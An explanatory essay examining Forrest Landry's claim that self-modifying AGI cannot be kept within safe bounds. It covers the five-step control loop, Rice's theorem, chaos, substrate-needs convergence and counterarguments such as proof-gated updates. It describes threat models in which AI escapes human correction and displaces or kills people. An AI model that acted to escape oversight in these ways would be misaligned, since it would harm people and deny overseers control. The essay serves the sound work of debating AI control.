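# Forrest Landry on the fundamental limits of controlling self-modifying AGI

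## What Landry claims, and what he means by AGI, control and safety

Forrest Landry is a philosopher and systems thinker whose work covers governance, community design and the risks of artificial intelligence. He argues that nobody can make an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. He holds that a system that acts across many fields and rewrites itself will have effects on the physical world that no controller can keep within the range humans need to survive.

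Landry thinks the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution, whereas many researchers regard it as a very hard engineering problem that more time and talent might solve. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, likens the search for a solution to the search for a perpetual motion machine, in which people took each failed design as a reason to try another.

Much of the accessible wording of the argument is Ellen's. Ellen calls Landry a mentor and, in the comments under *The Control Problem*, credits him with all of its technical argument, claiming only to have made it more intuitive. Landry's own essays, including *No People as Pets*, are on his website. He also explained the argument on The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released its GPT-4 paper. The show's *Transcript of EP 181* is rough, and neither Landry nor the show has revised it, so its exact wording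 deserves less weight than its general meaning. A year later, Will Petillo (2024) condensed one branch of the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Ellen helped edit that summary, and Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true.

### The argument in five premises

Landry and Ellen spread the case for uncontrollability over many pages, but its skeleton is short:

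1. Keeping humans safe from an AGI requires control of its effects on the world, including effects that nobody intended.
2. Control requires every step of a loop: detecting effects, modelling them, simulating what follows, comparing the result with a standard, and correcting.
3. Each of these steps meets fundamental limits, meaning limits that come from physics, mathematics or information and that better engineering cannot remove.
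4. Because an AGI modifies itself and acts on a world more complex than any model of it, the shortfall in control is larger than safety allows.
5. So nobody can keep an AGI within safe bounds, and nobody should build one.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry went through a similar list of steps and said that each faces insurmountable barriers, some physical and some mathematical. His best-known example is Rice's theorem, a result about what one program can establish about another. He calls the conclusion over-determined because failure at any one step would defeat the effort. If one of the theorems he cites were ruled out, he could still rely on the others.

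Premise 3 alone does not establish premise 5, though. A thermostat's detection and modelling are both badly limited. It cannot detect the position of any air molecule or predict when somebody will open a window. But it still keeps the room warm, because that takes very little control. Ellen grants that any method of control is incomplete, and that what matters is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which compares the two, and a list of limits only addresses how much control is possible.

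Premise 5 also contains a judgement about what to do. Ellen bases this judgement on the precautionary principle, under which the lack of any assurance against extinction is reason enough to stay well away from AGI. Landry's further reason is that he thinks the benefits are an illusion. When Jim Rutt put to him the common view that AGI would be the last invention humanity needs to make, Landry agreed that such a system could do anything possible but denied that it would do any of it for our sake. He therefore concluded that the only remedy is for people to agree not to start.

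### Narrow AI, general AI and self-sufficient machinery

Landry distinguishes narrow from general AI by the number of domains in which a system senses and acts. On The Jim Rutt Show, his examples of narrow AI were a program that answers medical questions and a robot that operates only on one factory floor. A general system responds in many domains and could take on more or less any task a person can do.

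His written definition is stricter. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen takes it from one of Landry's question-and-answer pages. A narrow system has a single domain, cannot modify its own base code, runs on one well-defined "meta-algorithm" (roughly, the overall procedure governing how it works), and has only aims that its builders fully defined. A general system has several domains and a possibility of self-modification that nobody can remove, so its meta-algorithm can become effectively anything. From this Landry infers that it is undecidable whether the builders alone defined all of the system's aims, meaning that no procedure could settle the question.

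Someone who thinks engineers could bound what a self-modifying system turns into would object that the last clause writes part of Landry's conclusion into the definition of "AGI". The definitions also leave a gap between narrow and general AI. A program that handles text, images and robot arms, but whose code stays fixed until an engineer changes it, fits neither definition, and many people would be content to develop AI no further than that.

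Rutt raised almost exactly this case, asking Landry to suppose that everyone agreed to forbid self-modification, along with any growth that humans do not direct. Landry allowed that this would seem to work, at least in the short term. But the loop he has in mind also runs outside the machine, when a system changes the world, companies see how it performed, and they design the next version accordingly. He said there are too many such routes for anyone to find and block them all, and competition pushes people to keep them open. So "self-modification" in Landry's sense includes changes that pass through human designers and supply chains. This makes his claim harder to avoid, but also much broader than the phrase "a program that rewrites its own code" would suggest. A reader can accept the claim about such a program without accepting it about supply chains.

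Ellen's definition requires more than Landry's. In *The Control Problem*, general AI means "self-sufficient learning machinery" made of connected artificial components. These components adjust their own configurations to get results across many domains, and they operate, maintain and produce their own parts without further human help. Ellen prefers "machinery" to "machine" because it need not have the fixed boundaries of a person. It could swap parts, copy code and spread over many sites. Under this definition, a company would count as general AI if it automated its entire chain of production and operation so that it no longer needed people to keep its components going. *Limits to Control*, a related page of definitions, calls much the same thing "fully autonomous AI".

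The two versions classify actual systems differently. Landry, talking on the day of the GPT-4 paper, was willing to call that model a kind of general intelligence because it responded across several domains. Ellen, writing less than three months later, placed it in a fuzzy gap between narrow and general. The AI systems of late 2026 still do not meet Ellen's definition, because people run the mines, chip plants, power stations and data centres they depend on, and a model that writes excellent software is not thereby maintaining or replacing its own hardware. Ellen's version of the argument is therefore about something that does not yet exist, and evidence from present models bears on it only indirectly.

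### Control, safe bounds and the long term

Ellen borrows a definition of control from the academic literature, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to achieve A's desired subset of state space. B's state space is the set of all conditions B could be in. For a heated room (B), these might be temperatures from 0 to 40 °C, with 18 to 22 °C as the desired subset. The thermostat (A) controls the room if it can bring the temperature into that range and hold it there.

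In the AGI case, B is vastly larger because it includes every part of the environment that the system's operation affects. A might be a group of people with an off switch, or a component that the AGI's makers built into it to keep it safe. Landry and Ellen mean their argument to cover both. They don't think a superintelligent controller would solve the problem, because it too would have to carry out every step of the loop, on a world that includes the controller.

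The desired subset is modest. Ellen counts an AGI as safe if the conditions it changes around the planet stay within the environmental range that humans need to survive, even if everyone is miserable. Ellen sets this low bar deliberately, reasoning in *The Control Problem* that we need to know whether AGI eventually kills everyone before we ask whether it satisfies anyone's preferences. If control cannot achieve even this much, it can hardly achieve anything more demanding, which helps Landry's case. But a lower bar also requires less control, which makes the shortfall in premise 4 harder to establish.

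The sources disagree on how long AGI must stay safe. Ellen's theoretical definitions all require it to stay safe forever. For practical purposes, *The Control Problem* gives "decades to centuries", *Limits to Control* gives hundreds of years, and *Fundamental Controllability Limits* gives over a thousand. Landry's own figures mostly concern speed. He told The Jim Rutt Show that people would hand over their social power to machines across two or three generations, too slowly to notice, and he asked whether the risk over the coming millennia could be anything below 99.99%. Ellen also reports Landry's estimate that extinction across the whole ecosystem would take less than 500 years.

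The meaning of Landry's claim depends on the period it covers. If an AGI had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance each year of pushing conditions outside the human range, the chance that it would do so at least once within T years would be 1 − 0.999^T, which is about 3% for 30 years, 39% for 500 and 63% for 1,000. For any constant annual risk, this chance approaches 100% as T grows. The same is true of asteroid strikes, so calling AGI "unsafe in perpetuity" gives almost no information about AGI in particular. (A risk that shrinks fast enough from year to year is different, because its total can stay small forever.) Landry's claim is informative when it covers the practical periods, and a claim about the next fifty years would need much stronger evidence than one about the next thousand.

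### Why good goals would not settle the matter

Much AI safety work asks how to give a system the right goals. Petillo says this work assumes that intentions define outcomes, so that if a sufficiently powerful agent wants something, it happens unless a stronger force opposes it. Landry's argument rejects this assumption. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen distinguishes a system that explicitly optimizes its outputs toward not killing us from one that does not in fact cause everyone's death. A goal in the program does not ensure our survival, which depends on what happens in air, water and soil, including whatever the program does not track.

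Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were safer in a kitchen than the toxic gases then in use, and for decades nobody knew that they were thinning the ozone layer. The inventors had good goals but lacked detection, the first step of the loop. Landry's critics can also cite this case, since scientists eventually found the damage and governments phased the chemicals out. A well-meaning AGI would presumably look for such side effects too, and look harder than we did. Landry has to show that it would still miss enough of them, or correct them too late.

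Landry's argument does not require the machine to be malicious. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said consciousness is irrelevant to anything he cares about in this debate. He added that agency can be implicit in how a system, its builders and its environment interact, even if no one programmed it.

### Uncontainability and substrate-needs convergence

Two conclusions here are easy to confuse. The first, which Ellen calls uncontainability, is that no method can give a sound statistical guarantee that the long-term chance of AGI causing human extinction stays below some acceptable level. (Ellen notes that the researcher Roman Yampolskiy had already used "uncontainable" to mean that an AI cannot be confined to a box.) The second is that extinction becomes practically certain. Having no assurance that a wild mushroom is harmless is a good reason not to eat it, but it is not the same as knowing that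 the mushroom is a death cap. Similarly, the five premises, if they hold, lead only to uncontainability.

Landry makes a separate argument for the death cap, which he calls substrate-needs convergence. Hardware wears out, so machinery that lasts must repair and replace its parts, and the parts will vary as it does so. Variants whose effects on their surroundings help to produce and maintain them will persist and spread, whether or not any program aims at this. Landry compares this to the first living cells, which had no wish to reproduce, but those that couldn't died out. In the better-known instrumental convergence, by contrast, an AI seeks resources because they would serve almost any goal it has. The selection Landry describes works on machinery of any intelligence, and he told The Jim Rutt Show that systems a tenth as intelligent as people would be enough. Over time, he argues, the surroundings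 come to suit machines, and those conditions kill people. Ellen's example in *The Control Problem* is that making chips involves melting silicon at above 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best in extreme cold, and a human body can't survive either temperature. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of posts on the theory, reaches the same practical conclusion as premise 5, that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

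The furnace example is weaker than it looks, since chip plants already keep their heat indoors and people live nearby. Ellen concedes that temperature and pressure are easy to measure and control locally, and bases the case on innumerable other conditions that machinery would need and nobody would be tracking. A commenter on *The Control Problem* considered displacement plausible but not logically necessary, because the machines could expand into the rest of the solar system and some symbiosis with living things is conceivable. Ellen replied that the commenter was treating the outcome as something robots decide, while the theory concerns effects that no part of the system represents or plans.

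That reply brings the dispute back to control. Selection can run unchecked only if nothing can detect and correct the dangerous variants, so substrate-needs convergence depends on the same shortfall as premise 4. Premise 4 does not depend on convergence. If the machines could leave for the asteroids or live alongside us, extinction would no longer be certain, but people would still lack the guarantee that Landry says they can never have.

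## The five steps of control and the limit claimed for each

A thermostat is a complete control loop. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), on a book that explains behaviour in terms of control systems, treats it as the classic case, with a reference point of, say, 70 °F. Its detecting, comparing and correcting are easy to see, but modelling and simulating are harder to find because the engineer did both in advance. The whole model is the assumption that running the heater warms the room, which is true often enough that the device needs nothing more.

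With AGI, the room becomes the planet, and the heater becomes a system that runs mines, factories and laboratories. Control then has to maintain every condition that people need to survive instead of one temperature, and no engineer can wire in a single assumption that covers them all. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals). A thermostat reliably returns to its set point, but more complex feedback systems can easily escape the control of well-trained operators.

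Landry listed five requirements for control on The Jim Rutt Show, and Ellen lists five steps in *The Control Problem*. They line up as follows:

| Ellen's step | Landry's requirement | In a thermostat | With an AGI and a planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Know the inputs | Read the air temperature at one spot | Register any effect that could matter to human survival |
| Model | Model what happens inside the system | "Heater on, room warms" | Represent the relevant parts of the world and how they interact |
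| Simulate | Predict the outputs | Nothing; the engineer did it | Work out where the effects lead |
| Compare | Compare outputs with a standard | Set 66 °F against 70 °F | Set conditions against the ranges humans survive |
| Correct | Constrain behaviour | Switch the heater | Stop or reverse the harmful effects |

The two lists describe slightly different controllers. Landry's "system" is the AI itself, and someone else tries to establish what goes into it and what will come out. In Ellen's list, the AGI, or a safety component inside it, tracks the outside world. Ellen's names suit both cases.

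Landry said that each requirement cannot always be met, and that nobody can always know the inputs completely and accurately. Most engineers would agree, since this claim covers small shortfalls as well as large ones. Ellen mostly frames the limits as questions for academics and names a known result beside many of them. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for help turning the argument into mathematics, counts dozens of results that show limits to control, but acknowledges that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation proving that control is insufficient. Someone still has to check what each result proves and how widely it applies.

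### Detecting effects

Ellen asks how well local sensors pick up effects spread across the environment, how much a signal degrades from noise over distance, and how much information is lost when hardware compresses sensor readings for storage.

For noise, Ellen cites Shannon entropy, which measures information but sets no limit by itself. The limit comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem on noisy channels. A channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N can carry at most C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. At a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz, a signal 15 times as strong as the noise allows 4,000 bits per second, and a signal weakened by distance to a hundredth of the noise allows about 14. But Shannon also proved that, below this rate, suitable coding can make errors as rare as desired. Such coding needs a sender that can add redundancy, such as a remote sensor reporting to base. A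 leaking chemical adds none, though measuring it repeatedly has a similar effect. Noise therefore slows detection, which matters most when the effect being detected is brief.

Ellen's point about compression is stronger. No later processing can recover information that a sensor has discarded. If a satellite stores each square kilometre as a single pixel, no software, however intelligent, can find one leaking pipe in the image. The only remedy is to look again with a better sensor.

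Landry also appealed to physics, telling The Jim Rutt Show that the uncertainty principle limits what anyone can measure at very small scales and that relativity puts sufficiently distant events out of reach. Both limits are real but tiny here. If an instrument locates a one-microgram grain of dust to within a nanometre, the uncertainty principle leaves its speed uncertain by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres per second, a drift of under two nanometres in a year. Light takes about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth.

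*On Controllability of AI* (2020), an early version of a paper by Roman Yampolskiy, describes a more general result by David Wolpert, who studied the physical limits of devices that infer facts about the world. Wolpert proved that infallible observation and guaranteed correct prediction are impossible, and concluded that such limits also apply to control, because control implies a weak form of inference. This rules out an infallible controller but has little bearing on fallible ones, which can still be useful.

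Coverage is the larger practical problem. A million monitoring stations spread evenly over the Earth's surface would each have to cover 510 square kilometres, and they would detect only the substances their designers had thought of. No theorem determines how large these gaps are, and more money would shrink them.

### Modelling the world

Ellen writes "Good Regulators etc." beside the modelling step, a note that points to two results from cybernetics. The older is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Suppose D different disturbances can strike a system, the controller has R possible responses, and for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of distinct outcomes below D/R. With six disturbances and three responses, at least two outcomes remain.

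This seems to favour Landry and Ellen, since an AGI is part of the world and so has fewer possible states than the whole, but the law's condition rarely holds so strictly. For example, many arrangements of the furniture make no difference to how warm a room gets. Ashby allowed for this: if up to k disturbances share an outcome under any one response, the minimum number of outcomes falls to D/(kR). If G outcomes are acceptable, the controller needs at least D/(kG) responses. With invented figures of a million disturbances, k = 1,000 and G = 100, it needs at least 10 responses. It would need at least a million if k were 1 and only one outcome were acceptable. Nobody knows k or G for the planet, but Ellen's minimal standard of safety makes G very large.

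Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. Its popular form is the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something narrower. They considered a regulator that responds to each state of a system, perhaps at random, and called it optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible (minimises its entropy). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, h: S → R, and this function is all that "model" means in the theorem. Many states can share one response, as when a thermostat maps every temperature below the set point to "on" and the rest to "off". The theorem doesn't require an internal replica of the world, and it covers only optimal regulators, so it leaves open how well a merely adequate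 one can do.

Karl von Wendt and Ellen rely on the popular form of the theorem when they object, in their summary of Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that people can't model superintelligent systems. A commenter agreed that superintelligence poses severe control problems but asked for the summary's definitive claims to be weakened to match the support for them, and was right to ask, at least where this theorem is concerned.

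Landry has a better argument about modelling that needs neither result. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, he points out that a control model must be simpler than the world, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. The boundary between relevant and irrelevant details can be very complex, and he regards finding it as a different kind of problem from modelling the relevant details. Adding layers of control doesn't solve it. Yampolskiy's example of an easy case, a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, avoids this problem because there is almost nothing outside the board to leave out. For an AGI acting on the planet, how often an omitted detail would be lethal is an empirical question, and Landry gives no estimate.

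### Simulating what follows

A chaotic system can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable over the long term, because small errors grow exponentially. Rutt brought up chaos on The Jim Rutt Show, and Landry thought the topic strayed somewhat from AI. Ellen gives it more weight, arguing that noise in an AGI's interactions can grow into much larger changes in the world.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, so that an initial error ε grows to ε × 2^(t/2) after t days. An error of 0.1% reaches 100%, making the forecast worthless, when 2^(t/2) = 1,000, which takes about 20 days. A sensor 1,000 times better starts from 0.0001% and adds only about 20 more days. Forecasting a year ahead would require a sensor precise to about one part in 10⁵⁵, and at that precision the uncertainty principle does become an obstacle.

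Ellen's other worry here is computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram for processes with no shortcut: to learn the state after a million steps, one has to compute roughly a million steps. Landry's example on the show was a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a computer can predict only by running the algorithm. Yet anyone can predict that a million outputs from a good generator, spread evenly between 0 and 1, will average very close to 0.5. Chaotic systems often allow the same kind of forecast. Nobody in March can tell whether it will rain in Berlin on 14 July, but July will be warmer than January. These limits therefore bite hardest when human survival depends on a particular detail and an average won't do. (Rice's theorem enters as well once the AGI has to predict code that it has not yet written.)

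Another reply, consistent with everything chaos theory proves, is that control needs less than prediction. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, repeated corrections can stabilise some chaotic systems. A chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns of motion that it would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed it. When the system nears such a pattern, their method adjusts one parameter slightly, so that the system's own dynamics carry it back towards the pattern. The method then measures the system again and makes another small adjustment.

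The rule x → 3.9x(1 − x), for example, is chaotic, but it leaves x unchanged at about 0.744. If x starts 0.01 above that value, one step leaves it about 0.019 away, and the error keeps growing. Changing 3.9 to 4.0 for that one step leaves x only about 0.001 away. This correction doesn't require predicting where x would have been fifty steps later. William Ditto and colleagues used the method that same year to steady a metal ribbon vibrating chaotically in a magnetic field.

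The ribbon had few relevant variables, a pattern worth maintaining, a parameter the experimenters could adjust, and sensors fast enough to track it. An ecosystem or a world economy may have none of these. Still, the reply shifts the argument from forecasting to correction, and Ellen has already partly made that shift. In the EA Forum version of *The Control Problem*, Ellen reasons that because an AGI can simulate only to a limited extent, it must keep tracking outcomes and correcting them. Chaos then makes the speed of detection and correction matter more than the length of the forecast.

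### Comparing effects with a standard

Ellen asks how the machinery would pick, weigh and sort effects into relevant dimensions of harm, and mentions the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete. The task in that problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity, given each item's weight and value. With n items there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and nobody knows a method that solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

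The appeal to this result is mostly misplaced. Checking whether a thousand conditions lie within safe ranges takes a thousand checks, not a search for the best subset. A problem like the knapsack problem does arise when a controller with a limited budget chooses which harms to monitor, but good approximation methods exist, and a choice within 1% of the best would do. Every version of the problem also assumes that the weights and values are known, whereas people don't know the values for environmental harms.

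One of Ellen's more serious questions at this step is which values the standard should embody when people's moral assumptions conflict. The minimal standard of safety removes much of that difficulty, since almost everyone agrees that the air should stay breathable. A controller can also check oxygen and heat separately, without weighing one against the other. But it still faces trade-offs when it has to act. Spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere, for example, would cool the planet but also damage the ozone layer, so the controller would have to weigh one danger against the other.

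The other serious question is whether a comparison can ever be comprehensive. Two substances may each be harmless at a given level but poisonous together. A thousand substances make 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three. The problem is missing knowledge about toxicity and has little to do with computational complexity.

### Correcting in time, and in the right place

Delay can make a controller overcorrect. In a shower with a long pipe, for example, someone who finds the water cold may turn the tap further before the first turn takes effect, and then be scalded. Ellen asks what the minimum delay between measurement and correction is, and whether local actuators (the motors, valves and other devices through which a system acts) can correct effects that have spread widely.

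If the error doubles every two days, a controller that measures it daily and pushes it back to 0.1% each time will keep it from exceeding about 0.14%, even if the system is chaotic. If the correction arrives 20 days late, the error will already have reached full size. In the simplest case, the error in a single quantity grows exponentially and the controller pushes back in proportion to its latest reading. Control theory shows that such a controller can stabilise the quantity only if the delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, which here is 2.9 days. A controller that also predicts can tolerate longer delays, but it depends on its model.

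Ellen asks about the latency of digital processing, which is usually a fraction of a second and would matter for something as fast as a failing power grid. Slow environmental damage involves much longer delays that faster processing would not shorten. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, stayed in the atmosphere for decades after governments had phased them out.

Ellen also argues that an AGI's control signals would be a tiny subset of all the physical signals in its environment. This proves little by itself, because the same is true of a pilot's control signals, and a small rudder turns a large ship when it acts at the right point. Control depends on whether such a point exists, and it often disappears with time. Closing a valve keeps a tonne of a toxic gas inside a factory, but once the gas has mixed through the atmosphere, it makes up about two parts in 10¹⁶ by mass, and no plausible set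 of machines could collect it again. Some effects, such as the loss of a species, may be impossible for any actuator to reverse. Limits on correction are therefore most serious for harms that nobody foresaw, because nobody knew to act while the harm could still be prevented.

### Whether the losses multiply

Ellen claims that the share of effects escaping control compounds from one step to the next. If each of the five steps handles 90% of the effects that reach it, the whole loop handles 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% per step, it handles about 95%. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the coverage of any step. They also don't show how many of the missed effects are dangerous.

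The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently of one another. If the steps all fail on the same 10% of effects, 90% get through all five, but if each step fails on a different 10% of the original effects, only 50% do.

It also assumes that the loop runs only once, though a control loop by definition repeats. Suppose an effect lasts long enough for five passes, and each pass has an independent 59% chance of catching it. The chance of missing it every time is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. Backup systems work in a similar way. A Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has worked with Landry and Ellen on formalising their argument, opens with the point that error-prone processes can combine into a much more reliable one if their error rates are below a certain threshold. Three independent detectors that are each wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority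 verdict only 2.8% of the time. If each were wrong 60% of the time, voting would increase the error rate. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* imagined 100 layers of defence that would all have to fail at once.

That reply depends on independence, as Ellen's multiplication does. When another commenter put faith in backups, Landry cited the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, despite the regulator's rules, the company's own procedures and the extra scrutiny that followed two earlier crashes. In his view, control fails where intelligence forgot to look. A hundred layers built on the same understanding of the world could all miss the same thing. Suppose the 10% of effects lost at detection are kinds that no sensor registers, while the losses at the other four steps are independent on every pass. Five passes then bring total coverage to just under 90%, and further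 passes cannot raise it above 90%.

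## Why self-modification makes prediction and correction harder

Unlike a fixed program, a learning system may not run the code that engineers tested, because each batch of inputs can change that code. If cₜ is the code at time t and xₜ is its inputs, learning produces new code, cₜ₊₁ = L(cₜ, xₜ). The old code has also acted on the world, so the next inputs, xₜ₊₁, depend partly on what it did. Predicting the code two rounds ahead therefore requires predicting how the present code will affect its surroundings, which brings in the problems of modelling and chaos. Ellen asks how an AGI could predict the behaviour of code it has not yet learned, from inputs it has not yet received, when its own earlier outputs are changing those inputs.

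In The Jim Rutt Show's rough *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry gave an everyday example of an AI's output feeding back into its training. People publish what ChatGPT tells them, and developers collect those articles from the web as training text for the next version. That loop is slow, but Google's Go-playing program used a similar one, learning from games against itself, and trained within a few days.

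Rutt suggested sending a language model a million test prompts and studying the statistics of its replies. Landry basically agreed, as long as the inputs stay within a known range, but argued that feedback moves them outside it. For example, a model might fail badly on a kind of prompt that makes up one in ten million. A million random tests would miss this fault about 90% of the time, though a fault that rare may hardly matter. But if the model's output changes how people write so that one prompt in a hundred is of that kind, the model will fail on 1% of prompts, a rate that nobody could have predicted from the earlier test results.

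Feedback doesn't always make errors grow without limit, though. Landry said that engineers can predict a bridge's behavior because their approximations converge, whereas an AI system is more like an infinite sum with no definite value. Whether errors converge depends on how much of each error is passed on. If each version of a model overstates some quantity by 1 percentage point of new error plus g times its predecessor's error, carried over through the training text, then after many versions the error is 1 + g + g² + … points. If g is 0.5, it levels off at 2 points. If g is 1.1, it reaches about 88 points by the 24th version. Landry does not estimate g or anything like it for any real system. Self-modification does help his case, because a system that rewrites itself can also change g, so a measurement made on one version may not hold for the next.

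### Rice's theorem and the alien message

Testing would matter less if somebody could inspect and certify each new version before it ran. Landry thinks this is impossible, mainly because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem treats a program as computing a partial function, which means that for each input the program either gives an output or runs for ever. Let P be a set of such functions that includes at least one computable function and excludes at least one other. As stated in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), the theorem is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its function belongs to P. The theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out checking facts about the program's text, such as whether it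 has fewer than 100 lines.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program M and input i, whether M ever stops on i. Suppose somebody had a checker D for the property P. Assume that the function with no outputs at all lies outside P (if it lies inside, swap "inside" and "outside" throughout), and pick a program G whose function lies inside. Now write a new program N that does two things with any input x:

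1. It runs M on i and ignores the result.
2. It runs G on x.

If M stops, N behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If M never stops, N never reaches step 2 and gives no output, so it lacks the property. We could therefore use D to determine whether M stops, but Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and i, so D cannot exist.

Landry explained Rice's theorem on The Jim Rutt Show by imagining a radio message from an alien civilisation. A security analyst has to decide whether the message is safe before anyone reads it, since it might carry a virus or prepare the way for colonisation. Virus scanners do much the same task with every incoming document. Landry treats the message as code and asks whether an algorithm could judge the safety of every such message. The theorem rules that out, and he concludes that no algorithm can certify an AI as aligned with human interests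 either.

He also draws a much stronger conclusion, which the theorem does not support. He told Rutt that, in the general case, nobody can establish that a system will be even 10% aligned for even ten minutes, and that no approximation is possible either. But ten minutes of computing is a finite number of steps, so a tester who knows the inputs can run a copy for that long and observe it. Landry answers that whoever runs the program has already taken the risk. That would be true of a message that harms its readers, but a program on an isolated machine can do far less harm if the isolation holds. The tester's bigger problem is that they don't know what inputs the system will receive.

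### Proofs about particular programs

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) makes an argument close to Landry's. It assumes that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world, and concludes from this that total containment is impossible.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts Rice's theorem but rejects this use of it. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but engineers only need to be right about the particular program they are working on. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The Cambridge group adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary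 subroutines, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

This reply seems right about the logic, but the practical difficulty remains, as CSER concedes, because complex programs can still have consequences that nobody intended. A trained neural network is also more like the alien message than like ordinary software, since nobody wrote its billions of numbers by hand.

Engineers can go further and run only programs that come with a proof of safety. This excludes many safe programs whose safety nobody has proved, but it never admits an unsafe one if the proof covers the right property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI from operations with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. It also describes a filter that checks each output and substitutes a harmless default if the output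 fails. Loops can break the guarantee, because a model that always finishes a single answer may never finish when it runs as an agent that calls itself repeatedly. The paper therefore proposes forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

Self-modification makes checking harder because the checker has to judge a stream of updates that the system itself proposes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proved that no automatic checker can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it. The result holds even if the checker can make random choices and err up to a third of the time. But a checker can avoid ever accepting a bad update if it is allowed to reject some good ones.

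How many good updates a safety gate must reject depends on how the gate works. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares gates that classify updates statistically with gates that require a proof. With a million proposed updates and a limit of one expected mistake, the best classifier in the paper's model could let through about 87 good updates, against about 500,000 for the proof gate. The proof gate accepts only changes too small to carry the system across a known safety margin. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted about 35% of the safe changes, though the guarantee in that test relied on an estimate of how sharply the model's behaviour responds to changes.

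Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a currently safe system will remain safe after its next change. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. This inference goes too far, because his result assumes a modification rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A rule that allows only changes with a valid proof of safety need not make any safe program unsafe, and a system can keep changing under it. He does say that his result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

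Such a rule is hard to rely on because Landry's definition of AGI includes a possibility of self-modification that nobody can remove. The rule would have to survive every change to the system, including changes that pass through human designers and suppliers.

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most programs. In 2009 the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of C matched their specification, which took more than ten person-years. AI is now reducing that work. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain logic problems must be to solve, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean can check proofs about programs in the same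 way. An AI that writes such proofs could attach one to every change in its own code, and a small fixed checker could verify it without anyone having to trust the AI. For code, this makes the Cambridge reply considerably stronger than it was in 2021.

Landry can answer that a proof about code covers the code's effects on the world only as well as someone has modelled the world. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could flip bits in memory it had no permission to change by rapidly reading neighbouring rows of the chip. A proof that one program cannot alter another's data assumes that memory keeps its contents, so on those chips the guarantee could fail even if the mathematics was flawless. To prove that an AGI's factories will keep the air breathable, someone would need a model of the atmosphere, the factories and everything that links them, and no proof checker can establish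 that the model includes every lethal possibility.

### Reasoning about successors without simulating them

In an online exchange with Ellen, a critic objected that "you don't have to simulate something to reason about it". Ellen replied that nobody can act to prevent a likely failure without being able to simulate it, and so predict it. Ellen's claim is false as a general rule. A proof that a sorting routine works covers lists nobody has seen, and a fuse protects a house from faults no electrician foresaw.

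The critic's example was logical induction, from Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slow theorem-prover produces results. The probabilities work like prices in a market. The inductor meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, it should learn to assign a probability of about 10% to the statement that a very distant digit of π is 7, long before anyone has computed that digit, unless an efficient trader could exploit some pattern in the digits. It can also assign probabilities to statements about programs that take too long to run and about its own future probabilities.

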